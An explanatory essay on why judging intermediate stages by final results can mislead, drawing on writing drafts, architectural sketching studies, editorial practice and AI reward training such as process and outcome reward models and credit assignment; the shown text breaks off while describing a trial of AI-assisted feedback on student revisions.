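# Why judging a process by its final product can mislead when its stages serve different purposes

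## What does it mean to judge a stage by the final product?

Most complicated work is done in stages. An architect sketches before drawing to scale, and a writer takes notes before writing a draft. Many AI systems also work in stages. Some write out a plan or a chain of reasoning before they answer, and many image generators start from random noise and gradually remove it. A stage is a part of a process that produces something for a later part to use. An intermediate product is what the stage produces, such as a sketch, a plan, a draft or a half-finished image.

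People mostly judge such a process by its final product. The client lives in the building, and the examiner marks the essay without seeing the notes. Since a verdict on the final product is often the only one available, people naturally apply it to the earlier stages too, and assume that if the essay was good, the draft must have been good. Teachers reason this way informally, and developers of AI systems do so numerically and on a large scale. The inference is sometimes sound, but it fails when an earlier stage had a purpose of its own that the quality of the final product reflects poorly or not at all.

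### An essay in four stages

A student has to write an essay on whether her town should close its main street to cars. She takes notes to collect material, including some she will never use, and to find anything that counts against her first opinion. She then writes a draft that argues from beginning to end, however clumsily, so that she has something to revise. In revision she changes the argument itself, and afterwards she proofreads to correct misspellings without changing the argument.

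Any of these stages can go well in an essay that fails. Suppose her notes include a traffic count from a neighbouring town that her argument needs, but she forgets to use it when drafting. The essay gets a poor mark for lack of evidence, though there was nothing wrong with the notes. Or she may proofread an essay perfectly when its argument is hopeless. A stage can also go badly in an essay that succeeds. Thin notes do no visible harm if a friend gives her the right report before the deadline, and a strong essay may get a top mark even though she proofread it badly and left four spelling mistakes.

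Drafts are harder to judge because a good one can look bad. Suppose a writer's argument fails on the third page because her own figures don't support her claim that shopkeepers would gain. She has stated the claim so baldly that she notices the problem and rebuilds the essay around a different point. In a smoother draft, a graceful transition might have hidden the gap, and it could have survived into the finished essay. A reader who compared the two drafts for elegance would choose the smoother one, even though it was worse at exposing the problem.

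Donald Murray, a journalist and writing teacher, thought his colleagues made this kind of mistake out of professional habit. In *Teach Writing as a Process Not Product*, Murray (1972) pointed out that English teachers train on literature, which is finished writing. He called this training "autopsy", and said they then read student papers as if they were literature too. This is one teacher's polemic against other teachers, but anyone who has to judge a draft can be tempted to do the same.

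### Three ways of applying the final standard

Suppose a teacher has two finished essays, with their notes and drafts attached, and prefers essay A to essay B. He also wants to judge the drafts. He could do this in three ways, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

He might copy back the final verdict to every stage. Essay A won, so A's notes count as better than B's notes, A's draft as better than B's draft, and so on down to the proofreading. He needs only the verdict and a record of which draft led to which essay, so he doesn't have to read the drafts. Copying back requires no extra marking and works for any number of stages, but it counts every stage of the winning essay as better, even one that nearly made the essay lose.

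He might instead judge each draft as if it were finished, using the marking scheme for the final essay. He could do this before the final essays exist, but he would be ignoring everything that happens after the draft. He would take off marks for spelling that proofreading would have corrected, and give no credit for a clumsy passage that would have shown the student her mistake. A similar problem occurs in AI systems that pass work through several models in turn. Developers often use a reward model to score the output of other models. According to *PARM* (2026), a paper on scoring such multi-stage systems, traditional reward models often learn to assess the output of a single stage without accounting for its effect on later stages.

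Or he might judge each draft by its expected final quality, which is the average quality of the final essays it would lead to if it were revised many times. This is hard to measure because each draft led to only one final essay, which might have turned out differently if the student had slept better or thought of a different opening. To find the average, the teacher would need the same student to revise the same draft several times with no memory of the earlier attempts, and would then have to mark all the results. Otherwise, he has to predict it from experience.

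The experiment is feasible with a language model because a developer can restart the model repeatedly from the same half-finished text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for crediting the steps of language models, describes one that does this. The model writes several continuations from a chosen point, a checker scores the final result of each, and the average score is the estimate.

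Expected final quality also depends on who continues the work. A sprawling draft full of ideas may be worth more than a neat one to a reviser with a week to spare, but less to a reviser with an hour. So the teacher has to specify who will revise the draft, and under what conditions, for its expected final quality to mean anything. Zhang stresses that the same applies to language models, where an estimate from continuations holds for the particular procedure that produced them.

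Copying back and expected final quality both yield outcome-derived preferences, which are rankings of stages or intermediate products based on a judgement of the final products. Judging a draft as if it were finished does not, because it applies the final standards to the draft without looking at any final result. The teacher can therefore stay wrong however many essays he reads. If rough drafts lead on average to better essays than neat drafts do, he will still prefer the neat ones.

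### What the mark leaves out

Some purposes of a stage matter only because of their effect on the final product. For example, if nobody were going to read the essay, the student would have no reason to proofread it, and the same is true of much of her searching and outlining. For purposes like these, expected final quality is the right measure in principle, even if it is hard to estimate in practice. By this measure, a draft that leads to better essays is a better draft, regardless of how it looks.

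A stage can also serve purposes that the mark does not reflect. The student may be writing the draft to find out what she thinks. *Writing as a Process*, a chapter in a university textbook, quotes Murray as saying that teachers should teach discovery through language, in which writers explore what they know and how they feel about it. The student might discover the night before the deadline that she no longer believes her thesis, and hand in the original essay anyway because it is due in the morning. The draft would have led to the kind of discovery Murray wanted without changing her mark. Her notes may also let a sceptical reader check her sources, and an outline may let the teacher object while she can still easily change course.

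The two cases call for different remedies. More essays will help if the problem is that one essay is a poor sample of what a draft could lead to, but not if the score omits the draft's purpose. For example, two drafts can have the same expected final quality even though one writer learned a lot from writing hers and the other copied it.

How much of a stage's value the final score captures depends as much on what is scored as on the stage itself. If a teacher adds an oral examination to an essay, the grade reflects some of what the student learned by writing it. Grading the whole year's work captures more of that learning, since what the student learned from one essay may show in the next.

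Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, draws a similar contrast in *The spectrum* (2022), between AI systems whose parts developers tune to an overall result and systems whose parts each have a role that people can understand and check. The paper warns that if a developer starts with a sensible division of labour but then adjusts every part to raise the final score, the parts could soon change so much that nobody can interpret any of them on its own.

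One example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi. One of its components takes a position and a move and produces the next position, as a model of the game would. Training only required the components to be consistent with one another and to choose good moves together, so this component need not represent the game in a form a person could read. That may not matter for winning games, but it does matter to someone who hoped to use the component to see what the program predicted would happen. The win rate doesn't measure whether the component serves that purpose.

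Ought favours supervising the steps, but it concedes that tuning the whole system to the result will almost always do better on any single measure. It also has a more practical reason for supervising the steps, because in long-range forecasting or policy decisions nobody has the outcomes to judge by.

### Training by reward

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next step. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. A trajectory is one run from the first stage to the final product, and a reward is a number that scores a step or a whole trajectory.

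To train a language model by reward, developers have it write many answers to many prompts, and each answer receives a score. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make the choices behind high-scoring answers more likely and those behind low-scoring answers less likely.

The score can come from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs a piece of code. Where no such check exists, developers collect preference pairs, each made up of two outputs and a label marking the better one. They train a reward model on these pairs to score new outputs in place of the people who supplied the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the score usually applies to the whole answer, as though its hundreds of tokens were a single action.

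A score computed from the final product alone is an outcome reward, and a score for an intermediate step is a process reward. The terms identify what is scored, but not the standard used to score it. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a piece of reasoning. In Lambert's account, its labels typically mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, based on the step itself and not necessarily on whether the model is on its way to the right answer. But developers can also label a step by letting the model continue from it repeatedly and counting how often it ends up right, in which case the label measures expected final quality. Zhang treats process reward models in general as a way of dividing up the final reward. Lambert's and Zhang's descriptions do not quite agree, since a step can be correct without helping the model reach the right answer.

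Copying back also has an exact counterpart in the outcome reward model. In the form Lambert describes, this model learns to predict at every token whether the answer will turn out correct. Its training data are finished answers with the final label, right or wrong, copied onto every token. If an answer has nine good steps and fails at the tenth, the nine good steps are also labelled "wrong". This can do less harm over very many answers, because the model uses the copied labels to estimate how often answers that begin in a certain way turn out correct. But the labels copied onto one particular answer still don't measure the quality of its individual steps.

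In reinforcement learning, the field that studies training by reward, "value" means the reward one can expect from a given point onwards. When the only reward arrives at the end, value is the expected final quality. A quiet move in chess earns no reward when a player makes it, but it can have a high value because wins tend to follow. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls. Lambert notes that value normally refers to the current policy and shifts as training changes that policy. Similarly, the worth of a sprawling draft depends on who revises it.

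### The credit assignment problem

Credit assignment means working out how much each step contributed to a result. Marvin Minsky described the problem in his 1961 paper "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". He observed that a game of chess ends in a win or a loss but involves a vast number of internal decisions. One approach is to divide the credit equally, so that if a million decisions went into a success, each gets a millionth. Minsky thought this worked only if the decisions were sufficiently independent of one another, and that machines that made such independent decisions were correspondingly weak at solving problems. He agreed with Allen Newell, another founder of the field, who doubted that a machine could learn from "win, lose or draw" alone in any practical length of time. Both wanted to break the task into smaller goals, each with its own test of success.

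Minsky's cautionary example was a machine designed to learn to write programs. It generated short programs at random, and when one worked, it credited the individual instructions in it. Minsky objected that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do something together. Whether an instruction to add two numbers is useful depends on what the rest of the program does with the sum.

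The problem has grown as models' outputs have become longer. By Zhang's figures, a reasoning model's answer runs from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000, and systems that use tools over many turns routinely pass 100,000. Yet one widely used training method, group relative policy optimization, gives every token in an answer the same credit, which is the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If a wrong tool call on the third turn causes a failure, the method penalizes the dozens of correct actions that follow as much as the mistake itself. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories.

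Even a perfect estimate of the value of a stage's output would not show how much credit the stage deserves, because the output also depends on what the stage started with. A draft based on excellent notes may lead to a good essay even if the drafting wasted half of them. To judge the drafting itself, the teacher would have to compare the essay he could expect from the notes with the essay he can expect from the draft.

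## What do architects want from an early drawing?

Architects draw a building many times before it is built, usually beginning with quick freehand sketches and ending with exact plans or computer renderings. By the 1990s a computer could turn one digital model into either kind of picture, so researchers could change the look of a drawing while keeping the design the same. Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues had written a program that imitates pencil sketches. In *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD* (1996), they asked architects when they would use such an image.

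About 150 architects and architecture students in several German cities received a questionnaire, and 54 of them (36%) returned it. Each respondent saw three images of one building, which students had designed as a term project: the plain line drawing that computer-aided design (CAD) software normally produces, a shaded image with solid surfaces, and the imitation sketch. Respondents said which image or images they would use to show a client a first draft, and which for a final presentation.

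Among the roughly 36 respondents who regularly used CAD, 53% (about 19 people) would show the sketch for a first draft, 33% the line drawing and 22% the shaded image. For a final presentation, only 8% (about three people) would show the sketch, while 50% would show the line drawing and 42% the shaded image.

Respondents who chose the sketch for a first draft generally said it made clear that the design was preliminary and kept attention off unsettled details. Many who chose the shaded image liked how it conveyed space. For the final presentation, respondents often said that a selection committee wants to see exact images. The few who stayed with the sketch hoped its originality would set them apart from competitors.

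The respondents also found the sketch more interesting, lively and imaginative than the other two images, and more likely to stimulate discussion and changes. They rated the shaded image least likely to stimulate discussion, and the line drawing clearest and most comprehensible. When Schumann and colleagues asked respondents how they would propose a change to the design, 69% said they would draw directly on the sketch, but only 33% would draw on the shaded image.

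To explain this, the researchers turned to the art historian Ernst Gombrich, who argued that viewers project their own experience and expectations onto a picture. To do this, viewers need empty or vague places and some hint of how to fill them. A shaded image has almost no empty places, and a CAD line drawing shows exactly where two edges meet. A sketch leaves more for the viewer to complete, which might make people readier to discuss and change the design. The researchers called their explanations rudimentary and did not test them in the questionnaire.

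The study is small, and its respondents were self-selected. They judged one building and reported what they would do with an imaginary client. The main limitation is that they said which drawing they would show, not which would lead to a better building. A client who scribbles on the sketch might improve the design or make it worse. Still, the same people applied different standards to the same images at different stages. Judging the first draft by the standards for a final presentation would rank last the image that most of these architects would choose.

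### The same design at different levels of finish

Viewers who don't know what a drawing is for may well prefer a finished drawing to a rough one. For *The Role of Sketch Finish and Style in User Responses*, Macomber and Yang (2011) showed drawings of a cube, a chair and a mobile phone to people recruited online, and obtained 584 usable surveys. Each person saw one object in four styles and ranked the drawings from least to most liked. One set of styles consisted of a rough shaded sketch, a half-finished drawing with construction lines, a clean shaded drawing and a CAD rendering.

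The rough sketch ranked lowest on average in every comparison, and people called it "messy" and "rushed". Among the shaded images, the clean hand drawing ranked highest on average for all three objects, but its lead over the CAD rendering was statistically significant only for the phone. The phone drawing took seven minutes, and the CAD rendering took two hours.

Macomber and Yang concluded that designers who want feedback should show clean, realistic hand drawings. But they asked people only which picture they liked, keeping the question deliberately open-ended to get an immediate reaction. They collected no feedback on the designs, so they could not tell whether the better-liked drawings would have produced more useful comments. In the German study, the image that architects found clearest was not the one they thought most likely to start a discussion. A designer who wants approval may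 therefore need a different drawing from one who wants corrections.

Professionals do not always reserve sketches for early work, either. Stahre, van Raalte and Heldal (2008), in *Sketching Techniques in Virtual Reality*, gave ten Swedish architects and ten engineers a virtual model of a housing area with roads and countryside, which they could view in seven styles. As a working tool, a hand-drawn sketch style received 21% of the choices and a photorealistic style 20%. For presentations, the sketch style led by 27% to 15%. This is hard to reconcile with the 8% in the German study, though a planning presentation often concerns a proposal still open to change, while the German architects had a selection committee in mind.

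Participants mostly disliked the plainest styles, with flat areas of colour or grey and hardly any detail, which the researchers had also expected to suit early work. Grey surfaces got 4% of the choices as a working tool, and nobody chose them as the best style overall. The sketch style participants preferred was fairly detailed, so they can't have liked it simply because it left things out.

One participant wrote that an overly realistic image can "lock the opinion" of what an area or building could become. Others complained that clients expected the result to look exactly like the picture, or that small details in a very realistic model drew too much attention. Stahre and colleagues also cite three comparisons from the 1990s that agree with the German ratings. Viewers found wobbly, hand-drawn images of a building more stimulating and interesting than hard-edged images of the same building.

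Polishing an early drawing can also change the design. The engineering student who made all the drawings for Macomber and Yang noticed that CAD required choices that never came up when sketching by hand, such as the object's material. An architect who needs a polished image in the first week may have to choose the window frames before deciding where the windows go.

### Seeing something new in a rough drawing

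Architects use drawings to get reactions from other people, but they also sketch for themselves, often before they have an idea worth showing. In *The Backtalk of Self-Generated Sketches*, Goldschmidt (2003) argues that people can read more out of a sketch than they put into it. She borrows the term "backtalk" from the design theorist Donald Schön to describe what a person notices in a drawing without having planned it.

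Goldschmidt's main example is Naomi, a nine-year-old girl who was drawing a woman in a dress. The dress came out too wide, so Naomi decided the woman was pregnant, which suited the love story she was illustrating. Goldschmidt thinks a question from the experimenter may have prompted this explanation, but she sees experienced designers do something similar deliberately. One designer told Goldschmidt "I like fuzzy stuff", because she could see more in it than in hard-edged drawings. She would cover the page with pencil lines, look for something promising, and erase the rest.

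Designers usually make hard-line drawings, which follow strict rules, once a design is fairly complete. They need these drawings to check many of the design's properties, but are less likely to find anything unexpected in them.

A rough drawing can also test an idea, if it is the right kind of drawing. The computer scientist Seymour Papert had cut an opening in his kitchen wall to get a view through a window across the hall, but was disappointed by how little he could see. He used a floor plan to explain the problem to a designer. The designer instead sketched an approximate section, a vertical slice through the rooms, which made it easy to point out the heights that limited the view, such as those of the counter and the windowsill. Even a perfectly accurate floor plan would not have shown these heights.

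The cognitive scientist Vinod Goel tried to define what makes a sketch ambiguous. A mark in a sketch can stand for several kinds of thing at once, whereas each symbol in a chess diagram stands for only one kind of piece. One designer drew a shape as a human head and later read it as a light bulb. Sketches are also "dense", meaning that between any two shapes there is always another, so a slight change to a line may amount to a new idea.

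Goel thought these properties help with what he called lateral transformations, in which a designer moves from one idea to a slightly different one. In a vertical transformation, the designer works out the same idea in more detail. Goel had observed many lateral transformations in preliminary design and many vertical ones in the later, detailed phases.

Goel then ran an experiment, which he describes in *"Ill-Structured Representations" for Ill-Structured Problems* (1992). Nine expert industrial and graphic designers each worked for two one-hour sessions on tasks such as designing a poster for a Shakespeare festival or a toy for a toddler. In one session they could use any tools they liked, and all of them sketched on paper. In the other they had to use MacDraw, an early drawing program, with its freehand tool switched off, so they could make only precise lines, boxes and circles.

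Designers made an average of 8.9 lateral moves between drawings per session on paper, against 3.2 in MacDraw. They also returned to an earlier drawing and reinterpreted it 2.4 times on paper and 0.67 times in MacDraw. The number of completely new solutions did not differ significantly, at 5.2 on paper and 4.0 in MacDraw. Paper seems to have encouraged designers to vary an idea once they had it.

The results may instead reflect that MacDraw was awkward to use. Goel replied that the designers should then also have produced fewer drawings and taken longer over each, but they did neither to any significant degree. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Changing a curve slightly takes a second with a pencil and may be tedious with boxes and circles, so the program could have discouraged small variations because they took effort, rather than because its drawings were unambiguous. With nine designers,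 the experiment could also have missed moderate differences in the other measures.

The experiment also did not cover the finished designs. Goel assumed that lateral moves are desirable because exploring more solutions helps designers find better ones, and he called this assumption unproblematic. But a designer can explore for too long. *Designing with sketches* (Brun, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) discusses later research on an industrial designer's sketches, which linked good, completed designs to a balance of lateral and vertical moves. In *Sketches of Thought* (1995), Goel made the wider claim that ambiguous symbols like those of sketching, painting and poetry matter to human thought in ways that computational theories of the mind can't accommodate. That claim, too, is about how people think, and it would not help an architect choose which of two sketches to develop.

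Architects use some early drawings to explore knowledge rather than to depict a possible building. Brun and colleagues analysed three sequences of sketches by one experienced architect and found that most of the content was knowledge rather than design ideas. The architect used the sketches to bring in knowledge from distant subjects, test it and discard some of it. Judging such a sketch by how closely it resembles the finished building would make little sense, even though it may have shaped the building a great deal.

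### When sketching did not help

Experiments only partly support the idea that ambiguous sketches help people design better. In one standard task, people have two minutes to combine three given shapes into a useful object in their heads. Goldschmidt reports that when the psychologists Anderson and Helstrup let people sketch during this task, the participants came up with more inventions, but there was no evidence that judges found those inventions more creative.

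In a later experiment, which Goldschmidt co-authored, Verstijnen and colleagues again found no overall difference in creativity. Participants placed shapes beside or inside one another no more often when they could draw than when they couldn't. But expert sketchers changed the shapes themselves more often when they could draw, for example by altering their proportions or cutting one out of another, while novices did not. Skill may explain the difference. The chapter *Thinking with Sketches* attributes the benefit of vague drawings to "constructive perception", which includes the ability to see the parts of a sketch in a new arrangement. Beginners may see only what they meant to draw.

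Drawings can narrow a person's ideas. Brun and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had seen sketches of possible solutions then produced ideas with similar features, an effect known as fixation. They add that the architect Frank Gehry urged his younger colleagues not to let their first sketch of a building trap them.

Bilda and Gero (2006) present the most direct challenge in *Reasoning with Internal and External Representations*. Six award-winning architects, each with more than 15 years of practice, designed one house while sketching freely and another while blindfolded. For the blindfolded design, they first memorized the brief and studied the site. After 45 minutes they took off the blindfold and quickly drew what they had in mind. Three experienced architects then scored all the designs out of ten, without knowing that anyone had worked blindfolded.

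| Average score out of ten | Sketching | Blindfolded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Innovation | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Meeting the brief | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Practicality | 5.6 | 6.8 |

Bilda and Gero found no significant difference in overall quality, but they warned against generalizing from six people. The tasks also differed. Blindfolded architects always designed a house for a painter and a dancer, while sketching architects always designed one for a couple with five children. If the family house was harder to design, that could have hidden a benefit from sketching. The judges scored initial concepts, which an architect would still have to develop into a building.

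A fuller account of the research, *To sketch or not to sketch?* (Bilda, Gero and Purcell, 2006), concluded that sketching is "not an essential activity" for expert architects in early conceptual design. Sketching could still be useful, and its usefulness may depend on how long the architect works. *The impact of working memory limitations on the design process during conceptualization* (2007) also compared six expert architects with and without a blindfold. After about 20 minutes without drawing, their mental activity fell below its level in the sketching sessions. The paper suggests that they had too much to keep in visual memory. On a project that lasts months, an architect may need the sketch simply to remember the design, however good or bad the sketch looks.

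## What happens when a first draft is edited as a finished text?

A first draft consists of sentences and paragraphs, just like a finished essay, so a teacher can easily start correcting it as though it were one. An architect can avoid this problem by showing a client a rough sketch that nobody will mistake for the final design, but writers rarely have that option.

In *Responding to Student Writing* (1982), the writing researcher Nancy Sommers reported that many teachers edited first drafts as if they were finished texts. She and two colleagues spent a year studying the comments that 35 teachers at New York University and the University of Oklahoma wrote on first and second drafts. They also interviewed some of the teachers and their students, and had all the teachers comment on the same three student essays.

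They also ran one of these essays through Writer's Workbench, a set of 23 programs from Bell Laboratories that checked spelling, punctuation and wordy phrases. Sommers thought most of the teachers' comments looked arbitrary, and many hostile, next to the program's calm remarks. But the program, like the teachers, judged the draft as a finished text. It rated the essay's readability at an eighth-grade level and reported that this was low for such a document, regardless of whether the student was about to rewrite it.

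### Two instructions for one paragraph

Sommers's main example is a student's paragraph about the Super Bowl, the championship game of American professional football. The student writes that tens of millions of people drop their plans every January to watch it, and mentions the price of the advertising. The student then suggests that the game is popular because people like to root for a team and some enjoy the pageantry, but concludes that these reasons alone can't explain such a big event.

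The teacher wrote sentence corrections between the lines and told the student in the margin to expand the paragraph and make it more interesting, which would take more research. Sommers calls this a contradiction. The corrections imply that the paragraph's meaning is settled, while the marginal comments imply that the student still has to work it out. If the research turns up a better explanation, the student may replace most of the paragraph, including sentences the teacher has just improved.

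The teachers' comments rarely indicated which problems mattered most. One teacher told a student to check the commas and semicolons and, in the same sentence, to "think more about what you are thinking about". A confident student could do the research first and leave the corrections for later, but Sommers argues that such comments encourage students to believe the draft is essentially finished and needs only better wording.

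Another student's draft argued both that nuclear power is an unpleasant option the United States must accept because it has nothing better, and that it is quite safe and should be the country's main source of energy. The arguments conflict, but the teacher's comments consisted of general rules, such as ending the first paragraph with a thesis sentence. The student could have followed all of them without noticing the conflict.

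Teachers knew that students would revise their first drafts, but they judged the drafts as finished work and commented as if they were justifying a grade. Sommers called this "a confusion of process and product". The teachers told the researchers that their training had covered grading and exercises to do before writing, but rarely how to comment on a draft so that a student would revise it well.

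Sommers wanted comments to suit the stage of the draft. On a first or second draft, she thought a teacher should respond as a puzzled reader would, pointing out missing information and breaks in the logic. Corrections to usage could wait, since many of the sentences would probably disappear.

### When students did what they were told

According to Sommers, students often followed every comment without improving the essay much, and some revised drafts were worse than the originals. She thought students' attention had shifted from what they wanted to say to what the teacher had asked for. They avoided changing anything the teacher hadn't marked, even if they sensed it needed work. Some teachers had also misread the draft and told students to condense a text that needed expanding.

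The evidence for this is thin. Sommers doesn't say how many drafts got worse, who judged them or by what standard. She had no comparison group of students who received comments only on their ideas, or no comments at all. Revising can make a draft worse, so some of these drafts might have got worse anyway. She also didn't study any professional editors, though she says teachers comment on writing for the same reasons editors do.

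Wallace and Hayes (1991), in *Redefining Revision for Freshmen*, came closer to a controlled test. They gave two groups of first-year students a text to revise. One group first received eight minutes of instruction in revising globally, which means changing the text as a whole and not just its individual sentences. They asked the other group only to make the text better. Judges rated the instructed group's texts significantly higher and found significantly more global revisions in them.

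Eight minutes of teaching is very little, so these students probably already had much of the necessary skill but did not think the task required it. That fits Sommers's view that students revise narrowly when they think revision means rewording. But Wallace and Hayes did not test whether early corrections do harm, and their students revised someone else's text, which they may have been more willing to make major changes to than their own.

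### Why publishers proofread last

Publishers give the two jobs that collided in the Super Bowl paragraph to different stages, and often to different people. Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards 2024* (2024), a guide from the Canadian association of editors, lists four stages:

| Stage | What the editor works on |
|---|---|
| Structural editing | The organization and content of the whole text |
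| Stylistic editing | Meaning and flow in paragraphs and sentences |
| Copy editing | Spelling, grammar, punctuation and consistency |
| Proofreading | A last check of content and formatting |

Names vary. Many publishers call the first stage developmental or substantive editing, and the second line editing.

Editors address structure before sentences mainly to avoid wasted work. The Center for Engaged Learning's *What Happens during Developmental Editing* explains that the editors of a university book series don't copyedit at this stage because the structural changes they request will also affect the sentences. If an editor corrects every comma in a chapter and then asks the author to merge it with another chapter, someone will have to correct the commas again.

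Each stage can also introduce mistakes that only a later stage can catch. Times Higher Education's *What is developmental editing and why does your scholarly manuscript need it?* points out that proofreaders look for errors introduced during design and typesetting, which nobody could have found in the manuscript. The article also warns that "vanishingly few" first drafts are ready for line editing, though this is professional advice rather than a count. *Novice editors, reach up the value ladder*, on a Canadian government language site, similarly says beginners tend to start with spelling and grammar and urges them not to.

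But the order isn't fixed. Editors Canada tells editors to expect stages to overlap or unfold differently, and some texts only get proofread. Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute, advises editors to read a story all the way through before changing anything, but then lets them choose what to fix first. Some prefer to clean up the details before looking at the big picture. This may waste little time in a short news story, where an editor can redo a few corrections in minutes.

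Individual editors also read the same text several times for different purposes. For *Professional Editing Strategies Used by Six Editors* (2007), Jocelyne Bisaillon filmed six professional editors at work. She filmed each editor for two hours and then interviewed them, according to *Le poids des mots*, a ULaval Nouvelles report on her research from Université Laval in Quebec. Their texts included a ministry report, a magazine article and a book for the general public, and their experience ranged from 18 months to 23 years.

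The editors almost always read a text three or four times. They read to understand a sentence or paragraph, to judge its language and clarity, to solve a problem, and finally to check that they had missed nothing. They corrected 57% of the problems immediately, and the most experienced editors corrected about 80%. When they couldn't correct a problem immediately, thinking about it for longer worked 76% of the time, while looking something up straight away worked 52% of the time. Editors with many years of experience also paid more attention to the intended reader and were more willing to rewrite a passage instead of correcting it.

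Bisaillon's study shows that skilled editors don't try to do everything in one reading, but not that the publishers' order produces better books, because she didn't assign any editors to work in a different order and the editors worked on different texts. The main reason for proofreading last is to avoid having to do it twice.

### Rough drafts, polished drafts and outlines

Writers can also edit their own drafts too early, by polishing each sentence as they go. The psychologist Ronald Kellogg tested whether this wastes effort or distracts writers from their ideas, and found that people who wrote a rough first draft neither finished sooner nor produced better work.

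In *Writing Performance*, Kellogg (1987) had college students write letters, with or without a written outline and with either a rough or a polished first draft. Students who wrote rough drafts reviewed their work at different times from those who wrote polished ones, as Kellogg expected, but their letters were no better and they were no more efficient. Outlining improved the letters but did not make the students more efficient overall.

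*Attentional Overload And Writing Performance* (Kellogg, 1988) reported similar results. Kellogg suspected that writers struggle because they have to plan ideas, turn them into sentences and review the result all at once. To measure how much time and effort each activity took, he had writers report what they were doing and timed their reactions to a second task as they wrote, since people react more slowly when they are concentrating hard. In the first experiment, judges again rated documents higher when the writers had outlined, but a rough draft had no advantage over a polished one.

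In the second experiment, outlines that writers made only in their heads improved their documents as much as written ones did. Both kinds let writers spend more of their time turning ideas into sentences, and Kellogg concluded that the benefit of a written outline doesn't come from storing ideas on paper. Galbraith, Hallam and Olive later pointed out that Kellogg had not examined what writers do while outlining. Still, the result is a problem for a teacher who wants to grade outlines, because the writers who planned in their heads would have had nothing to hand in.

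These experiments are evidence against the simpler claim that leaving a draft rough is enough to improve the final text, but they don't directly contradict Sommers. Kellogg's writers polished their own sentences, whereas hers received corrections from someone who would later grade them. A letter is also short and may need little restructuring, so polishing it early does less harm than polishing a long report whose argument is still changing.

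Kellogg also surveyed science and engineering faculty. Those who used written outlines more often wrote more productively, while using polished drafts did not correlate with productivity. These results agree with the experiments, though the survey can't show that outlining made anyone more productive. Kellogg continued to recommend rough drafts. *Learning how to write better* quotes a later passage in which he says they can reduce the number of mental processes a writer has to manage at once.

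Galbraith and Torrance (2004), in *Revision in the Context of Different Drafting Strategies*, agreed that existing studies clearly favoured outlines, but thought earlier researchers had tested the wrong kind of rough draft. Instead of making an outline, some writers use a draft to find out what they have to say, then rewrite it several times. Galbraith and Torrance found that a minority of writers, particularly more experienced ones, habitually work like this.

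In their experiment, this strategy worked better than the kinds of rough drafting in earlier studies, though outlining also clearly improved the texts. They also found that the effectiveness of revision depended on the kind of first draft. So researchers can't properly compare types of first draft without considering how writers will revise them.

In *Organize First or Write First?* (1991), the psychologist Marcy Lansman followed the writing teacher Peter Elbow in defending "freewriting", or writing quickly without stopping to edit. The result is long, repetitive and disorganized. The writer then picks out the good ideas, decides on a main point and builds a new draft around it. Someone who writes from an outline expands a short list into a text, whereas a freewriter condenses a long text into a shorter one. An editor who complained that the freewriting was repetitive would be objecting to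 a problem that the next stage is meant to fix.

Lansman admitted that she had no hard evidence for her method. She imagined a proper experiment in which 20 psychologists would practise one strategy or the other for a couple of years, then use it for their next paper. She wasn't sure what to measure, but she would have asked the writers whether they were pleased with the paper, whether they enjoyed writing it, and whether it contained good ideas. She expected the method to help more with a speculative chapter than with the methods section of the tenth experiment in a series.

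Her doubts apply to the laboratory results too. A student who has been told to write roughly may not know how to use the result afterwards. It is also unclear how well writing divides into stages. In *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (1980), Sommers criticized models in which writers move in a line from prewriting to writing to rewriting. Lansman cites later work by John Hayes and Linda Flower, who argued that people move back and forth between planning, writing and revising. A first draft may therefore contain one paragraph that the writer has revised five times and another that is little more than a note.

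### Different comments for different drafts

Sommers was still cautious decades later. In an interview for Shafer (2016), *Responding to Student Writing — and Writers*, she called commenting on student work a leap of faith, since teachers have "so little direct evidence" of how students use the comments. She still distinguished comments on a draft, which should push the student to strengthen or reorganize the argument, from comments on a final essay, which should offer lessons for the next one. But she now put more weight on dialogue. For example, a student might hand in a draft with a letter describing its difficulties and asking for help with particular parts.

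University guidance has largely adopted Sommers's priorities. East Carolina University's *Responding to Student Writing* tells instructors to give feedback before the final submission, and to deal with argument and organization before grammar. It cites her 1982 article for the finding that extensive sentence-level comments often distract students. This summarizes her report fairly, but her study could not establish how often such comments distract students or how much the distraction matters.

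At least one experienced teacher does adapt comments to the draft. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) analysed one instructor's comments on paragraphs in two university composition classes. They then asked six language models to comment on the same paragraphs. They gave the models the whole essay and the assignment, and told them which draft it was. The table compares the teacher's main types of comment with the share of comments that Google's Gemini 2 Flash devoted to mistakes.

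| Share of comments | First draft | Revision | Final draft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Teacher: assignment's requirements | 29.3% | 17.2% | 6.5% |
| Teacher: requests for more detail | 23.8% | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| Teacher: mistakes | 10.7% | 23.8% | 3.2% |
| Teacher: praise | 26.9% | 38.1% | 84.9% |
| Gemini: mistakes | 27.1% | 11.8% | 34.3% |

The teacher asked for more material in the first draft and turned to mistakes in the revision, roughly as a publisher would. On the final draft, when the students had no more revising to do, the teacher mostly gave praise. Gemini, by contrast, mentioned mistakes least in the revision. None of the models changed its comments between drafts as much as the teacher did. All six models were older or fairly small, so newer ones may do better. Almousa and colleagues also used the teacher's habits as their standard and did not measure whether those habits led the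 students to write better essays.

Comments from AI systems can improve a revision. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course. Teaching assistants commented on each student's first draft, either alone or with suggestions from a language model that they could accept, edit or ignore. The students then revised their drafts, and the two groups swapped conditions for the second essay.

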